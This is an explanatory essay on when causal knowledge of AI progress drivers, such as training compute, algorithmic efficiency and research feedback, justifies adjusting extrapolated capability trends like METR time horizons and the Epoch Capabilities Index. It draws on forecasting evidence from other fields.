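# When causal knowledge justifies adjusting extrapolated AI capability trends

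## Two ways to forecast AI progress

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at some future date, or when they will first reach a given level of ability. Companies use these estimates to plan investments, and governments use them to judge how soon they will need new rules. For most quantitative forecasts, forecasters start by measuring an ability in models from several successive years, plotting the scores against release dates and extending the line. A forecast that only extends the past trend of the quantity itself is a *baseline forecast*.

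A forecast that only extends the trend leaves out what the forecaster knows about why the line rose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier (among the most capable models of the day) to computing power, algorithms and data. Each of these is a *driver*, a cause of AI progress whose growth forecasters can track separately. A forecaster who has reason to think that a driver will soon behave differently than it has in the past can move the baseline forecast up or down. This adjustment is a *causal correction*. It can make the forecast worse if the forecaster has the cause wrong or misjudges the size of its effect. When should a forecaster expect the corrected forecast to be more accurate than the baseline?

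### A slowing input

Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every seven months for six years, while its main input has quadrupled every year. The measure must double six more times to reach 64 times its present value, so the baseline forecast is that this will take 42 months.

Now suppose the forecaster learns that in 14 months the input will slow from quadrupling every year to doubling every year. The input will then double once a year instead of twice. If the measure's growth rate falls in proportion, its doubling time will rise from seven months to 14. Two of the six doublings happen before the slowdown and the other four take 56 months, so the milestone is 70 months away. Nearer milestones are delayed less. A level 16 times today's is delayed by 14 months, and a level four times today's is not delayed.

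The second forecast is weakest in its assumption about how the input affects the measure. Both grew at constant rates for six years, and any two quantities that do so will track each other closely, whether or not one causes the other. The historical series alone therefore cannot show what the measure will do when the input slows. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as experiments that vary the input and hold everything else fixed. The baseline does not require this evidence, but it assumes that whatever kept the trend line straight will continue to do so.

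Such slowdowns are possible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach their longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. Developers could compensate by training on more chips at once, so the limit on run length does not by itself show that total training compute will grow more slowly.

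### Compute, efficiency and their product

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do that many. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

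*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. Forecasters usually express its growth as a yearly multiplier. At the commonly used value of three times a year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This multiplier is much less certain than the one for compute, because operations can in principle be counted, while efficiency has to be inferred by comparing models that differ in many other ways. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates roughly 2.1 times a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites estimates between three and six.

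*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with the older methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates its growth between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart. Training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which multiplies that growth by about 80 over four years, so effective compute grew something like 800,000-fold.

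Products become sums when one takes logarithms, and this gives the accounting identity on which most causal corrections rest:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency (all in logarithms)

If, in round numbers, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold (4 × 3). Base-10 logarithms turn this product into a sum, 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 (the logarithm of 12), so a forecaster can attribute 56% of the growth to compute and 44% to efficiency. Genewein and colleagues split compute growth further, into cheaper hardware (1.5-fold a year) and rising investment (2.5-fold). They then multiply by three for algorithms and round the resulting 11.25 down to ten.

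The identity also makes the example of the slowing input more precise. Suppose the input is training compute and the measure of ability follows effective compute. If growth in training compute slows from four times a year to two, and algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, growth in effective compute slows from 12 times a year to six. Its logarithmic growth rate then falls by 28%, not by half as the example assumed. The measure's doubling time rises from seven months to 9.7, and it reaches the 64-fold milestone after 53 months instead of the example's 70.

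Which figure is right depends on whether efficiency gains slow when compute growth does. The identity cannot settle this, because it holds by definition in both cases. There are reasons to expect efficiency gains to slow somewhat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it accounts for, measured in logarithms, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, so a developer who stopped scaling would forgo much of that gain. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. A forecaster who corrects for compute alone and leaves the efficiency term at its old value is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that efficiency gains will continue at the same rate when compute growth slows.

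### Measures of ability

Effective compute is an input, but people who use forecasts mostly want to know what models will be able to do. Two measures of ability recur in the literature.

The *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent here is a model with tools that let it act over many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent itself usually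 works for much less time than that. The agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and was inconsistent on the rest.

Horizons have since become too long for the tests. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

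The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, so that models from different years can be compared even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's table of frontier models, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

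The same table contains a good candidate for a *structural break*, a date when the process behind a trend changes, making earlier data a misleading guide to what follows. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the frontier of reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, compared with six for models without the technique. A baseline extrapolated in the summer of 2024 would have missed this faster growth, even if it had been corrected using only the growth of training compute.

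A *scaling law*, a fitted formula relating a model's error or capability to its size, data or compute, connects the inputs to these measures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) fitted one for the time horizon by comparing larger and smaller models within two families, each built with the same algorithms throughout. In this fit, ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. If the same holds for effective compute, growth of 12 times a year doubles the horizon every 7.4 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

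The agreement should not carry much weight, because the result depends on the assumed growth rates. The same formula gives 8.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency twofold, but 5.4 months if compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold. All of these rates are within or close to the published estimates.

### How far apart two forecasts can lie

Whitfill and colleagues also made two forecasts of when an AI agent will reach a 50% time horizon of one month. Extending the trend gives 2029. Replacing the assumption of steady compute growth with OpenAI's own projection of its spending, under which growth slows from about 2028, gives 2033. At a success rate of 80%, this correction delays the same milestone by seven years. The two forecasts use the same data on past ability and differ only in what they assume about compute and its effects, so the correction accounts for the whole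 gap.

Other causal knowledge supports adjusting the forecast in the opposite direction. *Research feedback* occurs when AI systems do part of AI research and so speed up AI progress. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index like the ECI (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth of training compute as the explanation and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

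In the earlier example, a speed-up of 1.9 times would bring the 64-fold milestone forward from 42 months to 22, while the slowdown pushed it back to 70. Neither correction is unreasonable, and both can apply at once. The model of Whitfill and colleagues cannot represent both, because it assumes that the compute available for experiments, not the supply of human or artificial researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve.

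Broader comparisons show larger gaps between forecasts but are harder to interpret. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models built on compute trends centre on the 2030s for AI that matches people at most valuable work, while the median answer in a large survey of experts was 2047. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since the survey asked about machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues also point out that few forecasts in the field have come due, which makes it hard to say which method deserves more trust.

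In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent doublings might have been faster than the older ones. She adjusted the baseline without making a claim about causes. By early March, METR had measured a newly released model at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too low.

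## Fitting the baseline trend and judging its reliability

To extend a trend, a forecaster must choose what to measure, which models to include, where the data should start, which curve to fit and how wide to make the error band. These choices can shift the forecast date of a milestone by a year or more, even before any causal correction. The time horizon is a good case study because several groups have fitted much the same data in different ways, and the dates of some of their forecasts have already passed.

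### Choosing a measure

Typically about four people attempt each of METR's tasks, and the task's human time is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of its 228 tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The curve that METR fits to an agent's results, from six attempts at each task, is logistic:

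log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how much its chances fall each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter.

METR's latest 50% horizon on this set of tasks is about 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same model's 80% horizon as about four hours. The two values are two doublings apart, which implies a β of about 0.7. Release dates matter only after the horizons have been estimated, when the forecaster plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against time and draws a line through them.

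Human time makes the horizon easy to interpret, but it ties the measure to tasks that someone can time. The ECI has no such anchor. Epoch AI builds it with item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the usual formula for a related index of mathematics benchmarks:

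chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. If a = 1 for both benchmarks, a model two units above the difficulty of an old benchmark should score 88% on it and 27% on a new benchmark that is three units harder. Both scores correspond to the same ability. If enough models have taken both benchmarks, Epoch AI can therefore place a model that took only the old one on the same scale as a model that took only the new one.

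If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and other models' pace of six points a year implies one every ten months.

Whether a trend is straight depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so calling a trend "exponential" partly describes the measure. Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's data by replacing log₂ t in the logistic formula with a flexible curve, the same for all models. In their fit, tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

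The frontier crossed that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Some of the fast growth in those months may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models. The tasks are unlikely to explain all of it, because the ECI, which does not use human times, also rises faster from late 2024.

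### Which models, and since when

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that set a record on release. This suits most forecasts, which are about the best AI available. It also introduces a small bias, because a model whose horizon was overestimated by chance is more likely to count as a record. The list of measured models also has gaps. In August 2026, METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

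The start date has a larger effect. METR's original doubling time of seven months came from data going back to 2019. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published doubling times for three start dates, with confidence intervals for most of them.

| Data from | Doubling time in days, 170 tasks | Doubling time in days, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
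| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the doubling time for the trend starting in 2019 on the larger set still uses those models' old measurements. The well-known "seven months" is rounded up from 196 days, or 6.4 months. The later starting points give doubling times of 4.3 and 2.9 months on the larger set.

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 roughly halves the doubling time. Changing the tasks shortens the two later estimates by about another fifth, even though the models are the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

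People who follow the series had noticed the faster pace earlier. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The same post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and this expansion must slow once it takes up a sizable share of their compute spending. This is a causal correction to a baseline that starts recently, and a forecaster who started the line in 2019 would need it much less.

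A recent start date excludes data from a process that may have ended, but it leaves few points to fit. METR's larger set contains only 11 record-setting models in all, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate. I would not put much weight on the difference between 89 and 131 days.

### Testing eight curves on later data

A forecaster can choose between curves by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

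It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a straight line. The second was a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third was a line that could bend once if a statistical criterion favoured the bend. The other five accelerate: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line fitted to that measure means the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

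Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, compared its predictions with all later data, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The first cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score, which Epoch AI had chosen in advance, was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used daily values so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. It then checked whether dropping a few observations changed the ranking of the curves, and the broad conclusions held under both kinds of check.

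On the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the single straight line did better, and there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at restricted conditions like WeirdML's, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated are based heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

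The study gives good evidence that a single line from 2023 is too slow for these three measures, but much weaker evidence about how fast the new trend is. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, and a six-month test cannot distinguish between curves that differ mainly in what they predict two years out.

The winning fit also uses some causal knowledge, since Epoch AI divided the models by how developers had trained them. That knowledge was less useful in advance than it seems in hindsight. In September 2024 a forecaster could have known that o1 was a new kind of model, but could not have estimated the new slope because there was not yet a trend in reasoning models to extend. The division also doesn't identify what caused the new slope, because longer computation at answer time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning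 all arrived within a few months of each other.

### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially, bends and levels off:

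horizon = γ σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The fitted sigmoid has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, where it reaches half its ceiling, γ. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 109 minutes for one from July, so the fitted ceiling must be near 200 minutes.

METR's estimates for newer models were already above 200 minutes. In December it had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though with an interval of 110 to 1,268, and a few days before the date on the preprint it put GPT-5.2 at about six hours. Eleven days after that date, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval whose low end, 5.3 hours, is well above 200 minutes.

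The sigmoid had nevertheless fitted the 15 points far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Much of this gap comes from scoring the errors in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is then about 17 minutes, several times GPT-4's horizon, so the errors on the last few models determine the result. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored the curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

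Their second model, which is more interesting for causal corrections, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the abilities of the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. Both the product and the exponential were too low by spring 2026. A trend that doubles every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025 reaches only about four hours in April 2026, a quarter of what METR measured. METR's update of November 2026, months after the predicted plateau began, still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

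Ge and colleagues also prove that if ability is the product of k technologies, each following a sigmoid, with their bends evenly spaced in time, then growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to k. The rate then drops by about one unit as each technology passes its bend, and growth stops after the last. Steady exponential growth therefore requires new technologies to keep arriving. On this view, the forecaster has to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which Ge and colleagues say only domain knowledge can answer.

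The past trend says very little about where a ceiling lies, and a little algebra shows why. Write the sigmoid as

L / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/D))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the bend and D the early doubling time. Long before the bend this is almost exactly L × 2^((t − t₀)/D). If the ceiling is twice as high and the bend comes one doubling time later, the early curve is the same. Early data can fix the combination of L and t₀, but not either of them separately.

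The signs of a coming bend are also faint. Three doubling times before the bend, the sigmoid is only 11% below a pure exponential, even though the ceiling is just nine times the current level. Five doubling times before, the difference is 3%. METR's horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is too imprecise to reveal an 11% shortfall. METR declines to fit a logistic trend for a similar reason, since small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. A straight line up to today is therefore poor evidence against a ceiling ten times today's level.

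### How wide the error band should be

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee explains that METR has to place a model between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, and the set had few tasks hard enough to establish the upper end for Opus 4.6. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

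The slope is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

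An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, if METR's strongest testers worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the estimated trend would be too slow. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

These intervals leave out part of the uncertainty in a forecast. METR's range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it covers chance variation in the test results but not the possibility that the trend will change. A close fit to past data doesn't account for that possibility either. Ge and colleagues report that METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but within about a year the frontier was well above the line.

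A better starting point is the size of past errors in forecasts made equally far ahead. Epoch AI's test measures these errors for forecasts up to a year ahead. For longer forecasts, the forecaster has to widen the band by judgment. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is a warning. She gave a 20% chance to a time horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had passed the lower figure by the spring.

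### Benchmark tasks and real work

A baseline can predict benchmark results correctly and still mislead about how well AI does real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. The tasks have automatic scoring and involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its testers, who come to each task without context, probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. Its November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

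Naam tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. He finds that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

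METR had expected part of this gap, since experts in a field can be up to ten times as fast as its testers, but Naam's ratios are larger than that. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the choice of success rate explains some of the rest. The paper estimates that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting each month's two success rates into METR's logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon, calculated the same way, rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

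This calculation is crude, with two points for each month and 80% values far outside the range of the data, but it fits both Naam's finding and OpenAI's more optimistic one. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing a fair share of short ones. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the benchmark trend may not carry over to reliable performance at work. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress in the OpenAI data.

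### A baseline for the one-month milestone

METR counts a month of human work as 167 hours. In March 2025 it extrapolated that the 50% horizon would reach that length between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. To get there from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. This would take 24 months at seven months per doubling, until April 2028, or 12 months at 3.5 months per doubling, until April 2027. METR's doubling time of 131 days would put the date in the summer of 2027.

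These dates start from the latest measurement, 16 hours. The old seven-month trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 167 hours in the middle of 2029, more than a year later than the same doubling time gives from 16 hours. The old line is the better starting point if recent models are above it only because of noise in the tests, but the latest measurement is better if progress sped up. Epoch AI's results favour the second explanation, since the ECI and the mathematics index accelerated too. But in that case the April 2028 date, which uses the seven-month doubling time, makes the odd assumption that the speed-up ended in April 2026.

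For tasks like METR's, the faster baseline therefore has more support, but its short history is a weakness. Reasoning models had been out for about 19 months by April 2026. Even under the common assumption that a trend will last as long again as it already has, this one would continue only until late 2027. Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 could be the start of another trend.

An error in the starting value matters less than the choice of slope. The milestone comes one doubling time later if the true horizon in April 2026 was eight hours, and one doubling time earlier if it was 32. The success rate matters more. From four hours at 80%, a one-month horizon is 5.4 doublings away, which puts it in late 2027 at the faster rate and mid-2029 at the slower one. If horizons on real work stay ten times shorter than on the benchmark, the 50% milestone for real work comes 12 months after the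 benchmark one at the faster rate, or 23 months after it at the slower rate.

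## What other fields show about correcting trends

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, but forecasters in other fields have been correcting extrapolated trends for decades, and researchers have compared many of those corrections with what happened. Whether a correction helped depended mostly on how much the forecaster actually knew about the cause.

### Knowing which way a cause pushes

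At a minimum, a forecaster may know whether a cause pushes a trend up or down. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) built a system that combined four simple extrapolations: a random walk (which forecasts no change from the latest value), a straight line through the whole history, and two kinds of exponential smoothing, which extend the recent trend. Its 99 rules, most of them derived from recordings of five experts at work, weighted these extrapolations according to 18 features of the series, including the direction in which known causes push. When the trend ran against those causes, the rules gave more weight to the no-change forecast and shrank the trend further with each year ahead.

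Collopy and Armstrong tested the system on 90 annual economic and demographic series, holding back the last six years of each. The system's median error was lower than that of an equally weighted average of standard methods, by 13% one year ahead and 42% six years ahead. On series whose causes they could not identify, the system did about as well as that average.

Most of the 42% has nothing to do with causes, because many of the rules cover other things, such as how unstable a series has been. In a follow-up paper, *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) ran the rules on 104 series with and without the direction of the causes filled in. Filling it in reduced the median error by 4% at one year and 12% at six. At six years, the error was 19.6% for the average of standard methods, 14.3% for the rules without causes and 12.5% for the rules with causes, so the causal information accounted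 for about a quarter of the total improvement.

Even this gain came only from series with clear causes. Armstrong and Collopy separately judged the causes, and one of them did so again three months later. They called a series clear if all the judgments agreed and neither was unsure. The six-year error fell by 14% on the 79 clear series but rose slightly on the other 25, from 13.0% to 13.9%, though that rise could be chance.

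They had more success with a single rule, which was to ignore a trend when its known causes should push the series the other way. For the twenty series with such trends, forecasting no change instead reduced the median six-year error from 19.9% to 11.9%. In four further data sets, the same rule reduced errors by about 17% one step ahead and 43% at long range. However, about three-quarters of the forecasts in those four data sets were for US Navy staffing, where the researchers had assumed that every trend ran against its causes.

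This rule is of little use to an AI forecaster, because more compute and better algorithms push capability in the direction it is already going. In the 84 series where trend and causes agreed, extending the trend gave about half the error of forecasting no change, which is decent evidence for extending an AI trend rather than assuming no change. The rule doesn't help when a driver keeps growing but more slowly, because the label "growth" doesn't specify a rate.

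### Damping, and when to leave a trend alone

A forecaster can also shrink every trend without knowing its causes. In damped-trend smoothing, the first year's forecast adds a fraction φ of the current yearly trend, the second year adds φ², and so on. If φ is 0.9, total future growth never exceeds nine times the current yearly trend. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, applied this method to Collopy and Armstrong's 90 test series. It was slightly more accurate than their 99 rules at one year (a typical error of 2.8% versus 3.0%) but less accurate at six years (14.8% versus 11.9%).

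The rules' long-range advantage came from two of the three groups of test series, and those two groups included several series that reversed abruptly. One series fell by 10% over the last six years of data that Gardner could fit, so the damped trend pointed down, but the series then grew by 250%. In the third group, the damped trend was more accurate six years ahead. Gardner concluded that the rules were not consistently better than the damped trend, a much simpler method, although they may be better in the long term.

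Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) found in *Golden rule of forecasting* that damping reduced error by an average of 12% across eight papers. Their "golden rule" is to be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the situation, which sometimes rules out damping. Their example is Moore's law, stated as computer performance doubling about every two years. The trend was long and its causes seemed likely to persist, so they argued that forecasting a slowdown would need strong evidence that the causes had changed. Forecasting a speed-up also needs a reason, such as a substantially improved product.

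The review covers 105 papers but has little evidence on causal corrections. The three most relevant guidelines are to split a series by its causes, to modify trends that conflict with causes, and to use prior knowledge to set the size of effects. For each guideline, Armstrong and colleagues had one paper that measured the gain, and Armstrong was an author of all three papers.

The paper on effect sizes is the closest to what an AI forecaster needs. In 1970 Armstrong forecast camera sales by averaging two estimates of each cause's effect, one from prior knowledge and one from regression. Compared with using the regression estimates alone, this reduced the error by 23% when he worked backward from later data to estimate 1954 sales. In a separate test on 11 countries he had left out of the fitting, using prior knowledge reduced the error by 40%. The useful information about effect sizes came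 from outside the series being forecast, as it does when AI researchers vary compute in an experiment.

Splitting a series into parts and forecasting each separately also reduced forecast error under certain conditions. For example, a forecaster can predict road deaths by projecting miles driven and deaths per mile, then multiplying them. Armstrong (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, reports that this kind of split more than halved the error on nine series that fully or partly met his conditions and did little for three that did not. The main condition was that the parts should be easier to predict than the whole. Training compute may meet it, but algorithmic efficiency is a doubtful case because published estimates of its growth vary widely.

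In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept the golden rule's main ideas but object to applying it automatically, because it addresses the average situation. Their objection has some merit here because a forecaster of AI capability has one unusual series.

### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Companies use software to extrapolate each product's past sales, and managers then adjust the forecasts for things the sales data doesn't reflect, such as a promotion next month. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much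 less likely to help than downward ones.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the same project, gives a breakdown for the three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household products. All of these forecasts were made one month ahead.

| Adjustment | Mean error before → after | Median error before → after | Made in the wrong direction |
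|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |

Upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of them were very bad. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) calculate that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. They blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

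At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. The retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much they expected to sell. Someone forecasting AI progress can make the same mistake by raising a central estimate because fast progress would be dangerous.

Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. Fildes and colleagues think this is because managers make large changes only when they have good information. If so, the larger adjustments did better because of that information rather than their size, and enlarging a weakly supported correction will only increase the error.

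The finding about direction also does not carry over directly to AI. People who sell a product have reasons to hope for high sales, but recent AI forecasts, including Cotra's for 2026, have more often been too low. A forecaster would need to know which way forecasts in the field usually err before distrusting adjustments in one direction more than the other.

Later evidence makes the average benefit look small. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Expertise seems to matter a good deal. A review that Armstrong and colleagues cite found that adjustments helped in six of eight studies where the people making them knew the field, and in one of seven where they did not.

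### When the relation itself changes

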